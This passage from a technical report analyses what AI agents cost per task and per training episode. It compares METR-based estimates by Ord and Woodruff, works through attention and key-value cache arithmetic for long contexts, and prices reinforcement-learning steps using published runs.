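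Ord's evidence is a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. Each curve shows the time horizon a model would reach with a given spending limit per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Ord slides such a line across the chart until it just touches a model's curve. The model is cheapest per hour at that point, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, the spending limit has to grow proportionally faster than the horizon.

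At their sweet spots, the models range from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. A human software engineer costs $120 an hour on the same chart. The models' hourly cost rises steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its curve flattens out. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

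Ord also marks a saturation point on each model's curve, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs both there and at the sweet spot. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that unsustainable growth in spending is driving part of METR's trend. If so, agents would be able to do tasks of a given length well before anyone could afford to use them for such tasks.

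Ord acknowledges that the chart covers only a few models, and that some curves turn upwards at the end because those models did not submit answers until the budget was nearly gone. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so Ord suspects that their true costs are several times lower. In a similar METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, longer horizons are still associated with higher token use, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller.

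### A reanalysis of what agents spent

In 2026 Anders Cairns Woodruff, a fellow at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came to the opposite conclusion using METR's records of individual runs. Woodruff calculated a cost ratio for each run, the cost of the agent's attempt divided by what a human would be paid for the same task. The main comparison uses each model's successful attempts at tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as that model's 50% horizon.

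The median cost ratio for current leading models was about 3%, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among the tasks each model completed successfully, the ratio fell as tasks got longer. Woodruff does not take this as proof that agents are more efficient on long tasks, because they solve few of them, and probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

Woodruff also tested how fast the horizon would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. For each model, Woodruff fitted one curve for the chance of success at each task length and another for the chance that a successful run stayed within the limit. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a run succeeds within the limit, and the affordable horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months,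 whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The tightest caps excluded some models, so those trends are based on fewer data points.

### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

Ord's figures imply a budget of $240 for GPT-5 to reach a horizon of two hours. In Woodruff's data, successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29. When Woodruff applied a spending limit as Ord's method does, but with GPT-5's own prices and METR's updated data, reaching a horizon of about two hours required a limit of roughly $10. With this intermediate figure, we can separate the causes of the disagreement.

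The drop from $240 to about $10 comes from the data. GPT-5's prices are much lower than o1's, and METR's change of tasks probably matters as well. The change raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from a little over two hours to about three and a half. Two hours was close to the model's limit on the old tasks, where a slightly longer horizon requires a much larger budget, but it is well below the limit on the new ones.

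The rest of the gap, from $10 to $1.29, comes from the method. The budget in METR's chart is the most the agent may spend on any one task, and any run that would have exceeded it counts as a failure. Most runs cost much less than this limit. The horizon also depends on results at every task length, so a success on an eight-hour task raises it, but only if the budget covers the run.

For example, suppose a model's successful attempts always cost exactly $1 per human hour, and its fitted horizon reaches two hours only when its occasional successes on eight-hour tasks count. Those successes cost $8 each, so the spending limit must be at least $8. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 an hour, four times the true rate. In GPT-5's case, successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours account for most of the rise in its horizon from about two hours to three and a half. Across the models Woodruff examined, the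 calculation overstated the median hourly cost of successful attempts by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much, the method is also unreliable for comparing models.

Woodruff's figures are therefore the better measure of what successful work costs, though they have their own sources of error. METR recorded only the total tokens in each run, so Woodruff assumed an equal split between input and output, which seemed a reasonable approximation based on a few runs with known costs. METR also ran different models with different software, which affects token use.

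On this evidence, the cost per hour of task has not risen as models have improved and taken on longer tasks. For a given model, the cost per hour does rise as tasks approach the limit of its ability, and Ord's curves show this despite the errors in their level. The data ends with horizons of hours, so it is unknown whether the cost ratio stays near 3% at a work week or more.

A cost ratio of 3% on tasks with a pass mark may not apply to long, open-ended research. METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. It gave the agents up to $10,000 per run and found the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same gain. That budget ranged from nothing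 to $3,300, depending on the model, and above it human work was cheaper. The costs included computing time for experiments, which Woodruff's cost ratio leaves out. However, METR did not test the newest models, and the volunteers' earlier improvements had made further gains hard to find.

Even at a constant cost per hour, the cost of each attempt grows in proportion to the length of the task. Woodruff's figures use each model's price, so they include any price changes between models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related argument by Ord, stresses that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. This decline helps a developer who keeps training on tasks of the same difficulty more than one who always trains at the limit of what models can do.

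### Paying for the failures

A company that uses agents may care most about the cost of a finished task. METR (2026) describes a measure of this called the cost of pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost of pass is $40.

A training budget uses the mean over all episodes instead:

**mean cost of an episode = success rate × cost of a success + failure rate × cost of a failure**

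If failures cost the same as successes, the average attempt costs the same as a success, whatever the success rate. But failures often cost more. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used up to half a million more tokens on the unsolved tasks, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task, so they keep exploring and rereading. But the unsolved tasks may simply involve more work, so the comparison does not isolate the cost of failing.

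Spending limits matter more in training than in Woodruff's main comparison because a failing agent may continue until it reaches the limit. Suppose a developer trained GPT-5 on one- to two-hour tasks with a limit of $10 per episode. If half the episodes succeeded at $1.29 each and the other half failed after spending the full $10, the average episode would cost $5.65, more than four times the cost of a success. Ord's budgets are close to what a developer would pay for failures in this worst case, though they are a poor measure of what successful work costs.

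Raising the limit may also add few successes. McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million tokens to 30 million raised performance by 0.3 percentage points. A developer who made the same change in training could pay for up to 14 million more tokens on each failed episode and gain about three successes per thousand episodes. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added nearly 12 points, so the right limit depends on the task.

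Woodruff also repeated the main analysis with failed attempts included. The median cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts are also expensive, and changed little for most other models. There was still no upward trend, so the flat trend in the main analysis is less likely to be a result of leaving out expensive failures.

But these figures are medians, and a developer's total bill depends on the mean. If nine attempts cost $1 each and a tenth costs $30, the median is $1 and the mean is $3.90. So Woodruff's results with failures included are better evidence about the trend than about the size of a training bill.

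For a 40-hour task, a cost ratio of 3% and a wage of $120 an hour give $144 for a typical success. This is about four times the $34 that comes from scaling up GPT-5's cost with a length exponent of 1. If failures cost twice as much as successes, the $144 estimate rises to an average of $216 per episode at a 50% success rate and $274 at a 10% success rate. These estimates cover only the model, at list prices, and are extrapolated from data on tasks of a few hours. A developer who has run a pilot on its own tasks should start from the pilot's mean cost, including every failure, and use the exponent only to extrapolate to longer tasks.

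## Adding the attention and memory cost of a long context

The list price is the same for every output token within a given context window. On a developer's own chips, each token takes slightly more computation than the one before it, because the model attends to a longer context. That context also fills memory that other episodes could use. In long episodes, the shortage of memory usually costs more than the extra computation.

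### The arithmetic behind one token

A language model is a stack of layers. To produce a token, it passes a list of numbers through all of them, and the length of that list is the model's width.

In each layer, the model multiplies the list of numbers representing each token by the layer's weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) performs about 2N of these operations per token, however long the context is.

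Attention adds work that does depend on the context. In every layer, the model turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the key of every token in the context to work out how relevant each one is, then adds up the values in proportion to their relevance. Comparing the query with one key takes about 2 × width operations, and adding one value takes another 2 × width. The total is:

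**operations per token ≈ 2N + 4 × layers × width × context length**

A standard dense model uses all its parameters for every token and has about 12 × width² of them in each layer, so 2N is about 24 × layers × width². Attention takes the same number of operations when the context is six times the width, regardless of the number of layers. For a model with a width of 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens.

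With 80 layers, that model has 64 billion parameters and needs these operations for one token, in billions:

| Context | Weights | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 129 | 3 | 131 |
| 49,000 tokens | 129 | 129 | 258 |
| 400,000 tokens | 129 | 1,049 | 1,177 |
| 1 million tokens | 129 | 2,621 | 2,750 |

The millionth token takes about 21 times as many operations as the thousandth. Over a whole transcript, the average token attends to only half the final context, so attention takes more operations in total than the weights do once the transcript passes about 98,000 tokens.

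Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces 2N but not the compute for attention, so the two become equal at a shorter context than in a dense model with the same total size, layers and width. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes V4-Pro as having 1.6 trillion parameters, 61 layers and a width of 7,168. If V4-Pro used all its parameters for every token, ordinary attention of that width would take as much compute as the weights at a context of 1.8 million tokens. Because it uses only 49 billion parameters per token, the two would be equal at 56,000 tokens.

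The width in the attention term is strictly the number of attention heads times the size of each. Heads are lookups that run in parallel within a layer, and in a textbook model their sizes add up to the model's width. V4-Pro has 128 heads of 512 numbers each, or 65,536 numbers. With ordinary attention and heads this large, the two terms would be equal at only about 6,000 tokens, so the design depends on comparing each query with far fewer entries than ordinary attention would.

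### How memory limits the number of episodes

A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *SPHERICAL KV* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this cache, which for a single token comes to:

**cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value.

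Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers with 96 heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, an ordinary cache would take 4.6 MB per token. K3 avoids this in two ways. In 24 layers it uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one short compressed list per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a program for running models, gives the resulting memory use:

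| Design | Cache per token | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in all 93 layers | 4.6 MB | 460 GB | 4.6 TB |
| MLA in all 93 layers | 105 KB | 10.5 GB | 105 GB |
| K3: MLA in 24 layers, linear attention in 69 | 27 KB, plus 54 MB per episode | 2.8 GB | 27 GB |

The first row is a total, which several GPUs could split by each taking different attention heads. The other rows show what each GPU must hold when eight GPUs run the model together.

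All the episodes on a set of chips share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. If the 64-billion-parameter dense model from earlier has eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which *DeepSeek-V4* describes as a common configuration, its cache takes 0.33 MB per token. On a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, the weights take 129 GB of the 640 GB of memory, which leaves roughly 500 GB for caches after some working space.

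| Context of each episode | Cache per episode | Episodes at once | Memory read per token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 152 | 4 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 15 | 41 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 328 GB | 1 | 457 GB |

The last column shows why each episode costs more when a machine runs fewer of them. To write a token, the chips have to read the weights and that episode's cache from memory. One reading of the weights can produce a token for every episode on the machine, so 152 episodes can share a reading that a single episode would need all to itself. As the context grows from 10,000 to 1 million tokens, the memory read per token rises about 110-fold, while the arithmetic rises 18-fold. When memory speed is the limit, the cost per token rises in line with the memory read.

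Memory usually limits how fast a model generates tokens. *SPHERICAL KV* places the shift from an arithmetic limit to a memory limit at a few thousand tokens of context. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes another family of models with linear attention, identifies the amount of cache the chips must read as a key factor in generation speed, including in reinforcement learning. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) treats memory capacity as the usual limit, because the cache grows with every token and every concurrent episode.

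The table underestimates how many episodes fit on a machine during training, because episodes start short. If the episodes on a machine are at different stages, their average context is about half the final length, so about twice as many will fit. But an agent waiting for a long test run keeps its cache in memory without producing anything, unless the system moves the cache elsewhere and loads it back later.

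### Two hundred turns

Suppose an agent, which rereads its whole context at every turn, takes 200 turns that each add 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and tool results. The context ends at 400,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens after the first turn, 4,000 after the second and so on, which adds up to about 40 million, or 100 times the final transcript:

**tokens read ≈ tokens added per turn × turns² ÷ 2**

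Without a cache, the model would process all 40 million tokens in full. For the dense model above, that would take about 74 times as many operations as processing each of the 400,000 tokens once. A cache saves more in longer episodes. The number of attention operations for a single transcript grows with the square of its length, and a model without a cache would repeat that work at every turn, so total attention operations would grow with the cube of the number of turns.

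Caching removes the repeated processing, but every new token still has to attend to the whole stored context. Both the number of new tokens and the length of that context grow with the number of turns, so the total attention computation grows with the square of the number of turns.

Prices for cached input follow the same pattern. According to i-SCOOP's *kimi k3*, Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached K3 input, $3.00 for other input and $15.00 for output. The table below assumes that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn and that the cache never misses.

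| Turns | Final context | Tokens reread | Total cost | Share spent on rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | $1.34 | 55% |
| 100 | 200,000 | 9.9 million | $4.17 | 71% |
| 200 | 400,000 | 39.8 million | $14.34 | 83% |
| 400 | 800,000 | 159.6 million | $52.68 | 91% |

Even with the 90% discount on reread tokens, doubling the turns from 100 to 200 multiplies the cost by 3.4, and the factor for each doubling approaches four as episodes get longer. If transcript length grew in direct proportion to human time (a length exponent of 1), cost would grow roughly as human time to the power 1.8 over this range. This is compatible with Woodruff's finding that cost ratios did not rise with longer horizons, because that finding compares different models on tasks of a few hours at most, while the table describes one model that keeps its entire transcript.

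A developer who runs the model on its own chips pays for the memory that holds the cache, for moving the cache and for computing attention, rather than a fee per cached token. With ordinary attention, these costs also grow roughly with the square of the number of turns, so estimates based on list prices grow at about the right rate even where the amounts are wrong.

The input also has to still be in the cache when the agent needs it. i-SCOOP reports that in coding work, more than 90% of the input to Moonshot's service is already cached. In the 200-turn example, a perfect cache would hold 99% of the input. If that rate fell to 90%, the cost would rise from $14.34 to about $24, because each miss costs ten times as much as a hit.

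Keeping caches available between turns takes some engineering. DeepSeek saves them to disk so that a later request with the same opening can load them. Every layer of its V4 models also keeps uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, and saving these for every position would take about eight times as much space as the compressed ones. One option in *DeepSeek-V4* is to save the uncompressed entries at intervals and recompute the few that are missing. K3's linear-attention layers keep a summary that each new token overwrites, so SGLang stores read-only copies at certain points and gives every episode a private copy to change.

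Rereading can account for most of an agent's tokens without accounting for most of its cost. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares four systems that direct a model through machine-learning projects. Cached reads made up most of the tokens in one system, Malena, with both models tested. But with Kimi K3, whose output cost more than four times as much as the other model's, the most expensive system was MLEvolve, which writes a great deal and uses no cache. Cost estimates for systems that explore many short branches should therefore start from output.

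### Reading only part of the context

Attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight, so a model could avoid most of the attention computation if it could find the important tokens with little computation. DeepSeek's V3.2 model uses this approach, called sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the lightning indexer, that scores every earlier token for relevance. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or about one in 64 when the context is 128,000 tokens long.

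DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention would weight most, then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and in users' votes, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. The comparison is fairly clean because the indexer was the only change to the architecture, but the extra training could have hidden a small loss from attending to fewer tokens.

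Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache that a system has to store or transfer. The model must keep the whole cache because it may need entries for the next token that it skipped for this one. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) notes that systems which process input on one set of chips and write output on another must still send the whole cache between them. In the dense-model example, sparse attention would greatly reduce the amount of cache read per token, but the machine would still have room for only one episode of a million tokens.

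The indexer also has to score every earlier token. Each score takes little compute, but the total still grows with the square of the context length, and *IndexCache* (2026) finds that it becomes a significant share of the compute used for attention in long contexts. The paper's method lets layers reuse one another's selections, so fewer layers need to run an indexer.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with progressively fewer indexers. With one-eighth of them left, scores on three long-context benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. With one in 32 left, they fell by 2.7, 8.6 and 29.8 points, though additional training reduced the 29.8-point loss to 5.2. Keeping half the indexers lowered one benchmark score by 2.7 points, more than any of the losses with one-eighth left, so small differences between the milder settings mean little.

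### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size summary

Linear attention adds each token's key and value to a matrix of fixed size instead of storing a separate entry for each token. The model reads from that matrix to retrieve earlier information. The work per token and the memory per episode are therefore the same at 1,000 tokens as at 1 million.

The drawback is that the model has to store everything it has read in one matrix. In SGLang's example, a text says that a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. The simplest form of linear attention adds both facts to the matrix and may return a blend of the two cities. Newer forms check what the matrix already holds for a key, write only the correction, and let old content fade. But a matrix can still keep only a limited number of facts distinct, so an agent that needs the exact name of a function it saw 150 turns earlier may not be able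 to retrieve it.

For this reason, most models with linear attention are hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a hybrid with a model that used MLA throughout, training both in the same way. The hybrid needed up to 75% less cache and generated up to six times as many tokens per second at a context of 1 million tokens. It also scored higher on all the tasks they tested and did better in reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence on quality than a comparison between separately developed models, but the hybrid was small, with 48 billion parameters and only 3 billion used per token.

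Larger models followed in 2026. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 250 billion parameters and three linear layers for each layer of full attention. It handles 1 million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation it would need with full attention in every layer. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses nearly the same ratio of linear to full-attention layers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* cites a total reduction in cache memory by a factor of about 36 for Ring-2.5-1T. Compressing the cache accounts for a factor of 4.5, and using seven linear layers for each layer of full attention accounts for the remaining factor of 8.

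In hybrids, attention compute grows more slowly with context length, but it still grows because the remaining full-attention layers read the whole context. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. By the formula above, attention would take as much compute as the weights at about 46,000 tokens if all 93 layers used full attention. With full attention in only 24 layers, it reaches that point at about 176,000 tokens. Beyond that, attention takes more compute than the weights, and the amount keeps rising with every token. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* tries to reduce this compute by restricting what the full-attention layers read, without retraining the model.

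A smaller cache doesn't guarantee a faster model. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that reduced the cache at 128,000 tokens from 18.6 GB to 6.47 GB and generated 2.3 times as many tokens per second as full attention, but two other hybrids in the same tests ran at 0.73 and 0.81 times its speed. Developers should measure speed on their own chips before assuming that a saving in memory will reduce the cost of an episode by the same factor.

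### Combined designs in 2026

DeepSeek-V4 shortens the cache and reads less of it. In about half its layers, it merges every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects up to 1,024 of these entries for V4-Pro to read. In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most.

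At 1 million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that the cache is about 2% of the size of one for a model with eight ordinary key-value heads. With 61 layers, that ordinary cache would take about 250 GB, so V4-Pro needs about 5 GB. The 500 GB of free memory in the earlier example would hold around 100 episodes of this length instead of two.

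At 1 million tokens, the indexer still has to score 250,000 merged entries in each of about 30 layers. With the published head sizes, that takes roughly 120 billion operations per token, more than the 98 billion for the active weights. DeepSeek performs the indexer's comparisons with four-bit numbers, so they take much less computing time than ordinary operations, but the number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the context length.

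Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, combines the two approaches in another way. It keeps the 69 linear layers and replaces full attention with sparse attention in the other 24, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Each sparse layer reads at most 2,048 positions per token. The model still has to store earlier tokens because they remain available for selection, so the change should reduce reading more than memory use.

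There is less evidence on quality at these lengths. V4's ability to retrieve details from its context is stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declines. On MRCR, a retrieval test at 1 million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Retrieval tests are also an imperfect guide to agents' performance, because agents can reopen a file to recover details they failed to retrieve from context. Reopening files uses extra tokens, which an estimate should subtract from the savings.

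### When episodes reach the limit

Every training run has a maximum context length, often because of memory limits. The 200-turn agent's context would exceed the 262,144 tokens that Mehta and colleagues allowed, so the agent would have to stop after 131 turns.

*EARL* (Tan, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that hit a much lower limit. A 4-billion-parameter model was learning to play Tic-Tac-Toe in episodes of about three turns, and GPU memory restricted the context to 8,192 tokens. The model's responses grew longer during training, and by step 13 its episodes had reached the limit. The system cut off the model's reasoning partway through and trained on the incomplete episodes. The average reward dropped sharply, and learning collapsed after step 15.

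This was one small model on one simple game, and Tan and colleagues do not report repeating the run with a higher limit, but the explanation is plausible. A truncated episode can earn a low reward even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, so the update discourages behaviour that might have led to success. Leaving truncated episodes out of the update, as Mehta and colleagues did, avoids this but wastes the longest episodes in the batch. If the hardest tasks tend to produce these episodes, the model also learns less from the tasks the training was meant to cover.

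Interruptions can introduce a similar bias. When a fault or a more urgent job stops an episode, restarting it from the beginning favours short episodes, because long ones are more likely to be interrupted again. *DeepSeek-V4* points out that this would teach the model to write less. DeepSeek's system records every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted episode can continue from where it stopped.

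Raising the context limit increases the memory needed for the weight update as well as for generation. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues put the memory for a training batch at 97 GB with a context of about 4,000 tokens and 354 GB with about 8,000, so doubling the context nearly quadrupled the memory. Longer contexts also increase the time spent moving data between machines. On a run with 1,024 GPUs and contexts of 32,000 tokens, transferring the batch took more than 20 minutes, over a quarter of each step's time. In their tests, one part of this transfer was about 11 times faster when data went directly between the machines that needed it instead of through a central one.

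Their system also changes how many GPUs share a copy of the model as the context grows. With 32 episodes at a time and short contexts, groups of four GPUs produced 31% more tokens per GPU than groups of eight. At 16,000 tokens and above, groups of eight produced 5% more. With 128 episodes of 32,000 tokens, groups of four ran out of memory, while groups of eight kept working. Tan and colleagues tested these changes for speed and stability, but did not show that they would have prevented the Tic-Tac-Toe collapse.

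A developer therefore cannot base the context limit on the untrained model's episode lengths. Episodes grew more than fourfold during training on *Libra*'s agent benchmark, and a limit of twice the initial average would have cut off much of the later work. The developer can summarise the context during the episode, which keeps it below the limit but discards detail. Otherwise, the developer should reserve memory for the longest episodes it expects late in training, and use their length to calculate how many episodes can run at once.

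## Pricing one training step and counting the episodes a budget buys

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize estimated that one task costs $480 in one training run, based on 64 episodes at $7.50 each (500,000 tokens per episode at $15 per million). They assumed five uses, for a total of $2,400 over the task's life, because laboratories usually train on the same task in several research and production runs.

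The table repeats the calculation for other lengths. It uses steps of 128 episodes, the batch size that Mehta and colleagues chose.

| Tokens per episode | Cost per episode | Cost per task (one run / five uses) | Cost per step | Episodes for $1 million | Steps for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 / $480 | $192 | 667,000 | 5,208 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 / $2,400 | $960 | 133,000 | 1,042 |
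| 2 million | $30 | $1,920 / $9,600 | $3,840 | 33,000 | 260 |
| 5 million | $75 | $4,800 / $24,000 | $9,600 | 13,000 | 104 |

Mehta and colleagues' run had 108 steps. $1 million would buy nearly ten runs of that length at 500,000 tokens per episode, but not quite one at 5 million tokens per episode.

### A dispute over the price of an episode

About two weeks after Mechanize, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave a much lower price in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, guessing that a long episode on a hard software task costs between $0.10 and $1. A laboratory might run 100 to 1,000 such episodes per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000.

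A commenter, jsd, noticed that the two estimates assume roughly the same number of episodes, since 64 episodes in each of five runs make 320. The estimates differ in the price per episode. ryan_greenblatt replied that the lower figure is lower mainly because companies also train on many smaller tasks that need little reasoning, and because list prices can easily be three times what the computing costs.

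Those two corrections account for most of the gap, because the two sides were largely pricing different episodes and defining cost differently. Dividing $7.50 by three gives $2.50, and then cutting the length from 500,000 tokens to 100,000 gives $0.50, which is in the middle of the lower range. For the hardest tasks, only the first correction applies, so $2.50 is a better guess than $1.

The lower estimate is for a single task. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that even this estimate was 10 to 100 times too small, because a training run might have 100 steps of 100 episodes each, or 10,000 in total. That is a reasonable size for a run, but a run can cover many tasks. Mehta and colleagues ran about 13,800 episodes on 1,700 tasks, or roughly eight per task.

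The choice of model matters as much as the markup. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million tokens, compared with $15 for Grok 4, so the same 500,000 tokens would cost $25 with Astra, and a group of 64 would cost $1,600.

A team that rents chips may pay more than a commercial service's list price. *SERA* (2026) describes a method that trains coding agents on generated examples instead of by reinforcement learning. Using this method to match one agent trained with reinforcement learning would cost an estimated $352 on rented GPUs, but $173 through a commercial service, possibly because a provider with many customers can keep its chips busier than a small team can.

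### Testing the other inputs

Mechanize's formula leaves out the cost of rereading, which matters more as episodes get longer. The agent in the earlier Kimi K3 example adds 2,000 tokens per turn, so its transcript reaches 500,000 tokens after 250 turns. At K3's prices, which also include $15 per million output tokens, the episode costs $21.68, of which $18.68 is for rereading the transcript from the cache. A budget of $1 million therefore buys 46,000 episodes, not the 133,000 that the formula gives. With rereading included, a 100,000-token episode costs $1.34, close to the formula's estimate, so the formula works well only for short episodes.

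Episodes can also lengthen during the run. *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, by Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, describes an experiment with an open model in which the average number of tool calls per episode rose from 20 to 51. At 2,000 tokens per turn and K3's prices, that change alone would raise the cost of an episode from $0.35 to $1.38. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports a smaller increase, from 18 turns to 25.

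*Group size* changes the cost per task in direct proportion. Chen and colleagues say 8 or 16 is usual, with 64 for hard tasks such as writing GPU code. Groups of eight would cut Mechanize's $480 per task to $60. But smaller groups are less likely to contain a success. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI, at laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 episodes. At 2%, only 15% of groups of eight would contain a success, compared with 73% of groups of 64. Each group that contains a success therefore costs about $400 with groups of eight and about $660 with groups of 64. Smaller groups are still cheaper by this measure, but by much less than a factor of eight.

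Developers pay for many episodes that never affect the model. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the system started more episodes than it needed and stopped the rest once it had a full batch, discarding 60% of those it had started. If the discarded episodes had used as many tokens on average as the others, each episode in the batch would have cost 2.5 times its own price. The true factor depends on how far the discarded episodes had got before they were stopped.

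Complete episodes can be useless too. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a public collection of software tasks. With the original tasks, only 62% of groups contained the differences in reward that the algorithm learns from. At that rate, if each group costs $480, each useful group costs about $780. A fifth of the useful groups came from tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions, so they taught the model the wrong thing.

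A training step needs processors for its *sandboxes* as well as chips for the model. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* (2026) puts the requirement at about one processor core per episode, so a step with 512 simultaneous episodes needs about 512 cores. NVIDIA could place these on the machines that already held its GPUs, but expected to run out of room as tasks became more complex. Sandbox failures that leave GPUs idle cost more than the processors do. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 sandboxes at once, some failed to start and others took an hour. The cause was a limit on their account with the sandbox provider.

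External services add fees and waiting time. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information and writes reports. Training it cost about $1,700, including $180 for calls to external services.

The estimate must also include the cost of buying tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and rarely $20,000. If a laboratory uses a $1,000 task in five runs, the task adds $200 to each run. That is small compared with $4,800 of computing, but more than double the $96 that the shortest episodes in the first table would cost.

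### What published runs cost

Measured GPU-hours avoid most of these assumptions because they already include idle chips, discarded episodes and the weight update. The next table prices four runs at $2 per GPU-hour, which *SERA* uses for H100 chips. The H200 and MI355X chips in the table are newer and may cost more.

| Run | Model size (parameters) | GPUs | Episodes per step | GPU-hours per step | Cost per step | Cost per episode |
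|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals, reproduction | 7 billion | 4 H100 | 256 | 0.6 | $1.10 | $0.004 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 9 billion | 8 MI355X | 128 | 2.1–5.0 | $4–$10 | $0.03–$0.08 |
| DeepSWE-Preview, 2025 | 32 billion | 64 H100 | 512 (inferred) | 46 | $92 | $0.18 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 235 billion | 256 H200 | 512 | 19 | $37 | $0.07 |

The first row comes from *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a log of attempts to repeat published training runs. The agent learned to do short jobs in a command-line terminal, such as reading a configuration file and writing a report, with at most 16 turns per episode. Each step took eight to nine minutes. Over 550 steps, its success rate on tasks it had not trained on rose from about 15.5% to 51%. The whole run would cost about $620.

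DeepSWE-Preview is a coding agent, not the benchmark with a similar name. Together AI reports that training the agent took six days on 64 GPUs, which comes to 9,216 GPU-hours, or about $18,400. *DeepSWE Preview* reports 200 training steps. The batch size in the table is inferred from the 512 sandboxes that the setup runs in parallel. *SERA* reports that a comparable agent from the SkyRL-Agent project took 4,601 GPU-hours to train, or $9,202.

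The largest model in the table was not the most expensive per episode. It uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and Chen and colleagues limited its context to 32,000 tokens. Their cost per episode follows from the system's speed of 1.95 usable episodes per second on 256 GPUs.

All four runs cost far less than $7.50 per episode, but only DeepSWE-Preview's cost was clearly between $0.10 and $1. This does not settle the dispute in favour of the lower estimate, because the models were much smaller than the leading laboratories' best ones, and the longest context limit that Zhang and colleagues allowed was 128,000 tokens, about a quarter of Mechanize's assumed transcript. The runs show that a small team can do useful research on short episodes for hundreds or thousands of dollars.

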